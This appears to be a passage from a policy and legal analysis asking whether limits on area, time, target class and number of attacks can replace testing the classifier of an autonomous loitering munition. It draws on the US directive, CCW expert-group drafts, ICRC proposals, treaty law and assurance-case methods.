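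Under the 2012 text, a munition that attacked the wrong side of a river at the right time would have met the limit on engagements. The 2023 text also limits the area, and its "other constraints" could include a list of target classes or a cap on attacks, although the policy mentions neither.

Both versions of the directive require testing, training and doctrine to support several results, including that the weapon stays within its limits and that it works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A geofence that holds perfectly is evidence for the first result but almost none for the second, which depends on the classifier, so an army could not satisfy the directive just by showing that its munition stays over the farmland. The 2023 version also separately requires rigorous testing of any AI in the weapon.

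"Sufficient confidence" is closer than "will ensure" to what a test can deliver, though it sounds weaker. The directive does not attach a number to it, so one program office could accept a false-positive rate of 10 percent while another insisted on 1 percent, which takes about ten times as many test trucks to show. The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself. It does tie the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. An army could therefore reasonably argue for a lower standard if the munition will fly only over empty desert, but the directive leaves reviewers to decide how much lower.

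The munition over the farmland would need their approval twice, before development and before fielding, because it attacks without supervision and does not defend a base or a vehicle. A tight area limit could remove this requirement. The directive classes a homing munition as semi-autonomous and exempts it from the senior review if the operator has selected the target and the unit's procedures maximise the chance that nothing else is in view when the seeker switches on. If a reconnaissance drone has just found one radar behind a barn and the planner confines the search to that field, the army could argue that a person has selected the target and that the munition only homes in on it.

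The argument has some force, but the exemption depends on the field containing nothing but the chosen target, and the directive doesn't say how likely that must be. The Harpoon crew off Hawaii also had one chosen target and procedures to keep other ships away. The exemption removes the senior review, but semi-autonomous weapons must still be tested.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate sections on testing and legal review. The Pentagon was reportedly reviewing the directive in mid-2026, so the 2023 wording may have changed since.

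### The UN expert group's drafts

The international text comes from a group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that also contains the mines protocol. The group's 2023 report had already asked states to limit target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, covers nearly everything in the munition's mission file. States should make sure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting:

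- the types of targets
- the duration of the operation
- its geographical scope
- the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously

The same draft calls for a defined perimeter and for restricting the weapons to "military objects". It also says that the system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, and that states should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. Because of the "and/or", a munition with no data link could comply by destroying itself when its time window closes, although that would not stop it from diving at a truck ten minutes earlier.

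The draft says that all these measures "should" be taken. It is stricter about the result they are meant to achieve, and prohibits any use in which the effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It also asks for testing in realistic conditions, so here too the limits were meant to accompany evidence about the weapon.

Much of this did not survive. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists further drafts of 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026, followed by the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The July draft dropped the restriction to military targets of a certain kind. The group adopted the final report on 4 September. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news weekly, compares it with the June draft and finds much more missing:

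- the cap on the number of autonomous engagements
- the ban on use when effects cannot be anticipated and limited
- the requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapon operates
- the rule against changing targets or mission parameters without a person's approval

This is a journalist's comparison, but it fits what Austria's delegate said in a public session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria regretted that the group had deleted important paragraphs after a few delegations demanded changes at the last minute. It is less clear what happened to the rule on mission parameters. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate was still commenting on a paragraph about them hours before the adoption, so some version of it may remain. Only the exact wording of the final report can settle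 what is left on target types, duration and area.

The requirement of predictability and reliability bore most directly on an uncertified classifier. 한겨레21 reports that Russia, India and Israel found terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" unclear. Türkiye argued that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for a system that learns. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, only for a predictable weapon. Pakistan's argument is stronger, because an error rate stated with a confidence level is a form of predictability that falls well short of certainty, and testers routinely produce such figures for other equipment.

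EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the final report's definition of such a system, which covers any combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In the United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that a particular formation picked out by the people planning an attack is a "specific group of targets", but that a weapon given a class and left to identify which objects belong to it stays within the definition. A munition sent to find "air-defence radar vehicles" is therefore a lethal autonomous weapon however small its area. The US directive makes nearly the same distinction and also does not treat a general class as a specific group.

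### A mandate without an answer on legal force

In November 2026, the CCW's review conference had to decide what to do with the report. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the conference's midpoint, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a majority of any size was not enough.

Talks on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty collapsed on 21 November after objections from Russia, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Drafting will continue until 2028, and the expert group is to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*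 (2026).

States resist binding rules for different reasons. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations, and opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a treaty. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that the United States, like Russia, prefers national guidelines, and wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

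By contrast, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued before the conference that even the reduced text was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. No international rule specifically requires the planner at the farmland to set an engagement area, a time window or a cap on attacks for a loitering munition. Any such duty has to come from national policy or the general law of war.

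### Why the Red Cross wants targets that are military by nature

Under the law of war, a tank is a military objective by its nature. A civilian object can become one through its location, intended purpose or present use. For example, a farmhouse can become a military objective when soldiers take it over, and can lose that status when they leave.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to carrying civilians before the strike. The person who listed the bus as a target was right at the time, and the weapon may recognise the bus correctly, but the strike still hits a civilian object. This is much less likely to happen with a tank.

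The ICRC cites the December 2025 draft as a text that contained this restriction. That draft used the term "military objects", which someone could read to include a bus in military use. The ICRC's proposed replacement rules out that reading.

Restricting the list to things that are military by nature also keeps the planner from choosing a class whose false-positive rate is bound to be very high. If a planner permits attacks on trucks that carry ammunition, for example, a camera cannot see the cargo, so a classifier that recognises 72 percent of ammunition trucks will presumably accept about 72 percent of similar milk trucks. In the smaller engagement area, with 2.5 civilian trucks expected and no military one present, the chance of a wrong attack would be about 83 percent, compared with 6 percent when the permitted class was radars and the false-positive rate was 2.5 percent.

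A limit on target classes relies on the classifier to apply it, so it does not protect a truck that the software mistakes for a radar. It also does not help when an object's class does not determine whether it may be attacked, as with a captured radar.

The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A munition that targets vehicles would not fall under this ban, even though the vehicles have crews.

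### From foreseeable effects to a lawful attack

Supporters of containment can put a legal argument in three steps:

1. Limits on area, time, target class and number of attacks make a weapon's effects foreseeable.
2. An attack is lawful only if its effects are foreseeable.
3. So an attack within such limits is lawful.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because foreseeable effects would be only one of several conditions for a lawful attack. A pilot who drops a single accurate bomb on a working clinic can foresee the effects, but the attack is still unlawful.

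The premises also have problems. Limits cap a weapon's effects more than they make them predictable. The planner knows that the munition will strike at most once, inside the fence and before 06:30, but not what it will hit. With the radar gone and no evidence about the classifier, the chance of a wrong attack in the smaller engagement area could be anything from zero to 92 percent, which is hard to call foreseeable. It is much more plausible that the effects are foreseeable in an area almost empty of trucks.

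The second premise rests on Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main written rules on attacks. It prohibits means of combat whose effects nobody can limit as the protocol requires. It also prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage, and a planner needs some expectation of the harm to apply that rule. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties, though many lawyers consider the core of these rules binding on every state by custom.

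Israel disputed part of this premise in September. According to 한겨레21, the Israeli delegation wanted to keep the word "limited" in the draft and delete "anticipated". It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require an attacker to foresee a weapon's effects in order to use it, because battlefields are full of surprises. The United States objected that another paragraph already required compliance with international law. Austria replied that the clause fully reflected existing law and that nobody had questioned it for years.

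Israel is right that no commander can foresee everything, but an army can measure at least part of its own weapon's error rate before any battle. A reasonable effort to assess harm would seem to include asking for that figure.

It is also hard to decide where a mistaken attack belongs in the legal analysis. The rule on excessive harm covers incidental damage, such as injury to a farm worker from an explosion that destroys a radar. But a truck that the munition misclassifies as a radar is the target of the attack. A planner who multiplied the chance of such mistakes by the harm and weighed the result against the value of the radar would be treating harm to the truck's driver as incidental. The risk belongs at least as much under the duties to choose and verify targets.

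### Two readings of "specific military objective"

Additional Protocol I calls an attack indiscriminate if the attackers do not direct it at a specific military objective, or if they use a weapon that cannot be directed at one. The drafters in the 1970s did not have to consider a weapon that is given a description of a target and finds the object itself, and the phrase "directed at a specific military objective" can be read in two ways.

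On the narrow reading, a person must have a particular objective in mind at launch, such as a radar that a drone saw an hour ago or a battery whose signals have been traced to certain fields. An attack on "any radar vehicle in the square" does not qualify, because it is directed at anything that fits a description and not at a specific object. The word "specific" supports this reading. So does the wording of the duty to verify, which falls on the people who plan or decide on an attack and implies that they know of something to verify. A planner who accepts this reading can satisfy it by drawing the area limit so tightly around a known radar that the munition is unlikely to find anything else.

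On the broad reading, a weapon satisfies the rule if it strikes an individual object that fits a lawful description, rather than firing across an area and hitting whatever is there. The rule's obvious purpose is to stop blind fire, and forces have long used weapons that choose among objects of a class. The CAPTOR mine waited for any hostile submarine, and the Harpy attacks any radar with a matching signal. The expert group's definition fits this reading better, since it includes weapons that choose within a class and does not make them unlawful for that reason. This is weak support, because the definition is in a non-binding text.

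A variation treats the land itself as the objective. Several states, including the United Kingdom, declared when they joined the protocol that an area of land can be a military objective, for instance because of its location. A mountain pass might qualify, but ordinary farmland with a radar somewhere in it probably would not. Even if it did, the trucks would keep their own protection.

The choice of reading changes what must be proven. Under the narrow reading, the attack depends mainly on intelligence about a particular radar, and the classifier has to find the target a person has already chosen. Under the broad reading, the classifier's description of the target directs the weapon. If the software cannot reliably tell radar vehicles from trucks, it is doubtful whether anyone can direct the weapon at a specific military objective at all. The broad reading therefore permits the freest use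 of the munition but needs the most reliable classifier, and an uncertified classifier is the least able to meet that need.

Sending ten munitions to patrol a district because it may contain radars could satisfy only the broad reading. Sending a single munition after one fresh sighting could satisfy either reading, if the sighting is good.

### The duty to verify

People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The mines protocol defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The standard therefore requires more of an army that has a spare drone and can wait an hour than of one under fire.

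At the farmland, people can verify a good deal before launch by checking how old the sighting is, watching the road and asking friendly units about captured equipment. After launch, the only check on the object before the munition dives is the classifier's output. Whether this check counts as verification depends on how informative that output is, and the limits have a surprisingly large effect on this.

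In the example from Kish and colleagues, the munition attacks the radar on 53.5 percent of flights and a false target on 31.8 percent. Of all the attacks it makes, the share that hits the wrong object is:

31.8 ÷ (53.5 + 31.8) ≈ 37 percent

With the area ten times smaller and the radar still inside, the figures were 70.0 and 4.0 percent, so the share of attacks that were wrong fell to about 5 percent. The classifier's report of a target deserves more trust because there are fewer trucks to produce false reports, even though the classifier itself is no better. An area limit can thus strengthen verification as well as contain mistakes. If the radar has driven away, however, every attack is wrong whatever the area, so verification also depends on the age of the sighting.

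The law sets no percentage for how sure an attacker must be. Most people would think a 37 percent chance of error far too high near civilian traffic. Whether 5 percent is acceptable is harder to judge, and would depend on how important the radar was and what else the army could have done.

All these shares assume a known false-positive rate, which an army that skips the tests does not have. Any army able to build the classifier can test it on several hundred trucks, though the sample will never be perfect. The duty to take precautions in choosing means of attack suggests that the accompanying duty to do everything feasible also covers choosing and preparing the weapon. If it does, a small engagement area is a poor excuse for skipping these tests, or for skipping an operator's confirmation when a working data link is available. It is not clear that a force that installs no link can rely on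 its absence to show that confirmation was not feasible.

### The duty to cancel

Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that civilian harm would be excessive. The protocol doesn't specify to whom this must become apparent.

On a demanding reading, the rule requires commanders to preserve, as far as is feasible, the means to notice changes and act on them. One can argue instead that nobody breaks the rule if nobody is watching, because nothing becomes apparent, but this reading would reward a commander for looking away. Türkiye put on record in September that human control should not have to be constant and direct in every phase, and most existing missiles would fail such a requirement. But there are many options between constant control and none, including keeping a second drone over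 the road or using a munition that needs an operator's approval before it dives.

A short time window makes the inability to cancel an attack matter less. If two vehicles an hour enter the small engagement area at random, the chance that at least one arrives is about 3 percent in a minute, 28 percent in ten minutes and 86 percent in an hour. With a one-minute window, the situation will usually be the same at impact as at launch. After an hour, the planner's information about the area is probably out of date, and nobody can act on what has changed.

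The munition's abort logic cannot fulfil the rest of the duty, because a car pulling up beside the radar can change whether the attack is lawful without changing anything the logic checks.

### Sensor-fuzed weapons in the cluster munitions treaty

States have once before spared a type of weapon from a ban because of limits built into it. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, prohibits munitions that scatter small explosive submunitions. Its definition leaves out those that meet five conditions, all of which must hold, and which are meant to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger of duds:

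| Condition | Nearest limit on the farmland munition |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | The cap on attacks |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | None |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | The target class, although the treaty names no class |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Abort logic |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | The back-up for when self-destruction fails |

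The exclusion covers artillery shells such as the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS. Each releases two submunitions that descend over a group of vehicles, search with their own sensors and fire at what they find. Germany, France and Sweden all belong to the treaty and could keep these shells.

The treaty is a better precedent for containment than it may look. Its negotiators accepted weapons that pick their own targets, provided they had features that an inspector can check by opening the shell. The CBU-105 has too many submunitions to qualify, at 40, however good its sensors are. Like a cap on attacks, the treaty limits the number of mistakes one munition can make, but not its error rate.

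These shells are a narrow precedent for the farmland munition. A gunner aims them at a place where somebody believes there are vehicles, and their submunitions search a small area for seconds. A loitering munition can search far more ground for much longer. The exclusion also exempts the shells from only one ban, so their users must still verify targets and direct each attack at a military objective.

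The treaty's third condition requires a submunition to be "designed to" engage a single target object, but the treaty sets no rate at which the classifier must pick the right one. A shell whose sensor regularly chose a tractor over a tank could meet all five conditions. The mines protocol, by contrast, sets percentages for self-destruction.

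## How much of the case for certification can the limits replace?

No treaty states how often a weapon may attack the wrong object, so an army that wants to field the munition has to choose a figure and argue that the munition meets it. Engineers present the evidence and reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose the army accepts a wrong attack on at most 1 percent of sorties, where a sortie is one flight by one munition.

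### The claims behind one sortie

In their templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield and colleagues start from a broad claim, such as "the system is adequately safe", and split it until evidence can directly support or refute each part. For the munition over the farmland, the top claim is that a sortie in this area at this hour has at most a 1 percent chance of a wrong attack. It branches into five narrower claims:

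| Claim | Evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The munition stays in the engagement area | Analysis of the geofence software, test flights under jamming, coordinates entered twice | The manufacturer and a test range; the planner for the coordinates |
| It stops in time | Clock tests, timed dives and aborts | The manufacturer and a test range |
| It attacks at most once | Inspection of the munition, which has one warhead | Anyone with access to it |
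| It meets few false targets | Recent observation of the area at the planned hour | Intelligence staff, for each sortie |
| It misjudges few of those it meets | Tests on a fair sample of the objects in such areas | The developer and independent testers, again after each retraining |

Most of this evidence applies to every munition of the type, so the army can gather it in peacetime. But the number of false targets has to be estimated for a particular piece of farmland on a particular morning. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point out that regulators license drugs as types but approve large civil engineering projects one by one. A certified classifier would resemble a licensed drug. If the army relies on limits of area, time and target class instead, a field unit must also check the conditions before every sortie, much as an engineer inspects each bridge, and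 it may have only an hour to do so.

The claims must also fit together. If the intelligence staff count trucks but the classifier also reacts to grain dryers, the count and the test on trucks can both be right while the top claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "side claim" for the reason the supporting claims together establish the top claim, and they expect engineers to justify it like any other claim. Here, the side claim would be that the count and the classifier test cover the same objects in the same light and weather.

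Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater suggests that a claim is false, such as a scout's sighting of a truck in the area this morning. An undercutting defeater weakens the evidence without contradicting the claim, for example if trees hid part of the road from the observers.

Doubts about separate claims can add up. Anyone can confirm that the munition has one warhead, but if the army is 95 percent confident in each of the other four claims, it could be as little as 80 percent confident that all four hold. To be 95 percent confident in all four, it might need almost 99 percent confidence in each. Bloomfield and colleagues describe combining such doubts numerically as a research topic, so reviewers will often have to rely on judgement.

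Aviation regulators look for three properties: intent, correctness and innocuity. The limits help most with innocuity, because a working area limit prevents an unforeseen reaction of the classifier from causing a strike outside the permitted area. They don't help with intent, because the training images still partly define the target. For correctness, it must still be shown that the classifier misjudges few of the objects it meets, and the limits determine how many errors are acceptable.

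### The false-positive rate that still needs proof

If the limits hold and the radar has gone, the search model allows a false-positive rate of at most about 0.01 ÷ N under a 1 percent cap:

| Illustrative setting | Expected false targets, N | Highest acceptable false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Empty sea | 0.01 | 100%, so no evidence about the classifier is needed |
| Small farmland area, 10-minute window | 0.38 | 2.6% |
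| Quiet front | 1 | 1% |
| Full search in the example from Kish and colleagues | 25 | 0.04% |
| Town | 100 | 0.01% |

A classifier with the 2.5 percent error rate used by Kish and colleagues would barely pass in the small farmland area, but its rate would be about 60 times too high for their full search. Showing that a classifier meets the rate required for the town would take almost 30,000 error-free tests, a hundred times as many as for the quiet front.

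The limits can therefore replace all the evidence about the classifier in some places and hardly any in others. To reduce the number of false targets in the town to that on the quiet front, a planner would have to draw an area that excludes 99 of every 100 of them and still contains the radar.

The table also assumes that the fence, the clock and the fuze never fail. A planner who sets aside a tenth of the 1 percent for such failures has to lower every rate in the table by a tenth.

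### The count of who is there

An army that relies on a small number of false targets (N) must show that N is in fact small. Suppose the quiet front holds ten false targets where the planner expected one. A classifier that just meets its 1 percent limit will then make a wrong attack on almost 10 percent of sorties. A tenfold error in the classifier's estimated performance would do the same damage, but it is easier to discover because a developer can repeat a test, while nobody can recreate the conditions at the front on a particular morning. The people who count the trucks may also belong to the unit that wants the radar destroyed, and so may have a motive to undercount.

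Reports from Gaza describe how such counts can go wrong. According to Just Security, the Israeli military divided the territory into 620 sectors, each several city blocks in size, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels to estimate how many residents remained. Intelligence officers then assumed that a building's residents had left at the same rate as the rest of the sector. If 90 percent of a sector had left, the estimate for a building with 50 prewar residents would be five. If all 50 had stayed, that estimate would be a tenth of the true number, even though the sector average was right.

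Firstpost's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, which relays a New York Times investigation, says the military often used this kind of model instead of extensive surveillance of a single building. +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* cites two intelligence sources who said the army treated neighbourhoods as evacuated while knowing that many of the houses it bombed were full of civilians.

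Those strikes are evidence about how far a claim that an area is empty can be trusted. The munition's assurance case would use such a claim in place of tests on the classifier. The strikes are not evidence about autonomous weapons, because people ordered them, and in a dense city.

The US military has a formal process for estimating collateral damage, but a 2018 study quoted by Defense Daily found that nobody had calibrated it against real-world data. A planner who used its methods to count civilians would not know how large the error might be. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* lists undetected civilians alongside misidentified targets as causes of harm. The munition is exposed to both, since an overlooked truck raises N and a misjudged one raises p.

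One response to weak evidence is to assume a higher risk. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues rate a risk by its likelihood and severity, and treat a low likelihood based on weak evidence like a higher one based on strong evidence. Their sample table is too coarse for this purpose because its lowest band, 0 to 20 percent, covers both a munition that errs on 1 percent of sorties and one that errs on 19 percent. But a planner could apply the idea directly to N, for instance by multiplying any count based on phone data by ten. The classifier would then need a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent on the quiet front.

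Some counts deserve more trust. A radar search shortly before launch can find most ships on open water, and the count needs to stay accurate only for the few minutes of the attack. Farm tracks under trees are harder to search.

### Harm, repeated errors and campaign totals

A cap of 1 percent per sortie limits how often the munition strikes the wrong object, but the expected number of deaths also depends on whether that object is a truck with one driver or a bus with 40 passengers. A lighter warhead protects people nearby more than it protects those inside the vehicle.

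Because the cap applies to each sortie, wrong attacks can still add up over a campaign. An army that flies 1,000 sorties with a 1 percent cap should expect ten wrong attacks if each sortie carries the maximum risk. If it would accept only one, it has to lower the cap to 0.1 percent, which reduces every acceptable rate in the table tenfold. Even over the empty sea, it would then need evidence that the false-positive rate is below 10 percent.

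Ten is an average, and if the errors are independent, the total will usually lie between 4 and 16. But every munition of the type runs the same software, so the errors may not be independent. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an update contains a fault that makes every munition attack wrongly. The average is still ten in 1,000 sorties, but it now comes from a 99 percent chance of no wrong attacks and a 1 percent chance of 1,000. The limit of one attack per munition does not prevent this, because each munition attacks wrongly only once.

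An army could reduce this danger by launching new software in small batches and stopping when the results look bad. It might, for example, suspend the weapon after four wrong attacks within 100 sorties. If errors are independent, this rule would stop the weapon needlessly about 2 percent of the time when the true rate of wrong attacks is 1 percent, and would stop it about 99 percent of the time when the rate is 10 percent. It would also reveal bad counts of civilians, since the army would be checking the combined result. But someone has to find out what each munition hit, and a munition without a data link cannot transmit that information.

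A low total of wrong attacks can also hide who bears the risk. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) takes up a warning from research on self-driving cars about "risk subsidy", in which a favourable average conceals unacceptable behaviour in particular conditions. Suppose 900 sorties cross empty desert with no wrong attacks, and 100 fly near villages, where 10 percent end in a wrong attack. The average across all the sorties is 1 percent, a tenth of the rate near the villages. The cap therefore has to hold in each setting as well as across the campaign.

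### Whether limits can stand in for tests

In January 2024, the Stockholm research institute SIPRI presented a very similar imaginary weapon to a group of experts, most of them lawyers specialising in the law of war. Bruun (2024) describes it in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* as an anti-tank munition that could loiter for two hours over 20 km² with no link to an operator, and that recognised targets with 85 percent accuracy in clear weather and uncluttered surroundings.

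Many participants considered 85 percent accuracy too low anywhere. Others would accept it in places where a failure would mean hitting bare ground. When the organisers replaced the hand-written recognition rules with machine learning and raised the accuracy to 95 percent, about half the group ruled the weapon out because it used machine learning, while the other half thought strict limits on time and area could compensate for that.

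These accuracy figures don't give the false-positive rate. If the weapon mistook 15 percent of false targets for tanks, the 1 percent cap would allow it to encounter an average of 0.07 false targets, or one per 300 km². At an error rate of 5 percent, the cap would allow one per 100 km². The half who trusted limits could therefore be right about a desert but wrong about almost any farmland.

The case for limits is strongest where an army could lawfully attack without a classifier. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of an autonomous weapon clearing an enemy trench, confined to that purely military site and a narrow window of time. An army may shell such a trench without making a new judgement about each shell, so it is hard to see why a weapon that classifies targets before firing should need a stricter test. The essay also argues that a weapon's reliability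 always depends on who uses it, for what task and where. Simpson and Müller similarly expect autonomous weapons to be acceptable soonest in air-to-air combat, underwater, in space and in nearly uninhabited areas.

This argument is persuasive for the trench, except that the weapon might kill soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Bruun's participants split evenly over a munition that targeted soldiers in trenches, partly for that reason. The argument does not extend to the farmland, because an army could not lawfully shell the whole square in the hope of hitting one radar. The justification for each attack there depends on the classifier, so its quality matters.

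Others want limits and thorough testing together. In the joint SIPRI and ICRC study *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) doubt that limits on target, time and area could be enough in most combat. They would add control of the surroundings, such as keeping civilians out, and human supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings. Bruun's participants broadly agreed that developers should test such a weapon in conditions close to those it will be used in, and that users should know its failure rates and the movements of civilians well beyond the target area. Most also became uneasy once more than one element was unpredictable. The farmland munition already involves two such elements, a learned classifier and civilians who may be present.

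This combination leaves a margin for error. If an army has good evidence for N = 0.1 and for p = 1 percent, the chance of a wrong attack is about 0.1 percent, so either figure could be ten times too low and the weapon would still meet the 1 percent cap. An army that relies on an empty area alone doesn't have this margin. The drawback is delay, which matters to soldiers whose aircraft the radar is already tracking.

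A more sceptical view is that limits create unwarranted confidence in the weapon. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI developers of giving the names of established safety methods to much weaker practices, which creates a "veneer of safety". Khlaaf also co-wrote the Dstl templates, so she objects to empty assurance cases rather than to assurance cases in general. The paper is mainly about large general-purpose models, but its warning also applies to a munition whose maker has excellent data on the geofence and none on how the classifier handles trucks. A buyer may see many test results and not notice that none of them covers the most likely way for the weapon to kill a driver.

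The warning about false confidence matters most where N is a guess. Over open water that someone has just searched, the confidence can be justified, and certifying the classifier would add little protection. Over the farmland, a reviewer can guard against false confidence by asking for the evidence behind the count and the false-positive rate before reading the rest of the file.

### Who decides what risk is tolerable

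Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a system must achieve its tolerance level. In their scheme, public authorities set the level, engineers build to it, and commanders must stay within the approved conditions of use. If the level permits, say, one attack on a civilian for every 100 on combatants, and everyone did their part, nobody is to blame for the deaths that remain, though somebody may still owe compensation. The choice of level therefore determines which deaths count as nobody's fault, but commanders still have legal duties to verify a target and cancel an unlawful attack, whatever the level.

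They set two conditions for the acceptable level of risk, and the stricter one applies. The weapon must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. An army that meets its 1 percent cap by limiting the weapon to a small area would therefore still have to improve the classifier if it feasibly could.

A baseline for comparison with human forces comes from the research organisation CNA, which found that US drone strikes in Pakistan since 2011 appeared to cause civilian casualties about 8 percent of the time. A munition that makes a wrong attack on 1 percent of sorties looks much better, but CNA's figure includes bystanders near a genuine target and the 1 percent does not. The number of attacks also matters. If people would have carried out 100 strikes and cheap munitions make 1,000 possible, civilians are worse off despite the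 lower risk per attack, because there are ten wrong attacks instead of eight harmful strikes.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject any threshold based on human performance, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people. This is a sound objection to comparing a classifier's score with a soldier's. It has less force against Simpson and Müller, who compare the total risk to civilians under each kind of force, whatever causes it. The harder problem for their approach is estimating that total before the weapon has been used in combat.

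Peacetime engineering offers another kind of threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West recall that the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Suppose 1,000 sorties a year fly over a district of 50,000 people, each sortie has a 1 percent chance of a wrong attack, and every wrong attack kills one resident. That averages ten deaths a year, or 200 per million people, twice Starr's bound. Nobody expects war to be as safe as nuclear power, but the calculation converts a rate per sortie into a yearly risk that residents could recognise.

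Braun and colleagues explain that under the US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, the procuring authority decides whether to accept the risk that remains after the designers have reduced it. They add that the people at risk may not be the ones who decide. In their main example, an air-defence missile drops debris on the city it protects, so the residents bear a risk but also benefit from the defence. They propose comparing the risks of deploying such a system with those of leaving the attack unanswered. For the farmland munition, that comparison would have to include truck drivers who may gain nothing from the radar's destruction.

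Starr thought that in a democracy a technical expert's role ends with measuring the risk, and Khlaaf and Myers West want elected bodies and regulators to set the threshold. This would stop a manufacturer from choosing its own pass mark, but the truck drivers would still have no say, because they live under the other side's control and cannot vote in the country that launches the munition. Blanchard and colleagues would have the threshold set in an international forum that includes civilians and humanitarian organisations as well as armed forces. They decline to propose numbers because no consensus exists, and they admit that it is difficult to define a global community that could legitimately decide.

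Publishing the chosen figure would at least let outsiders object before the army fields the weapon. Braun and colleagues favour honest communication about risk but warn that full disclosure can increase the threat. An enemy who knew that planners sent the munition only where they expected less than one false target could keep the munition away by parking a few trucks around the radar.
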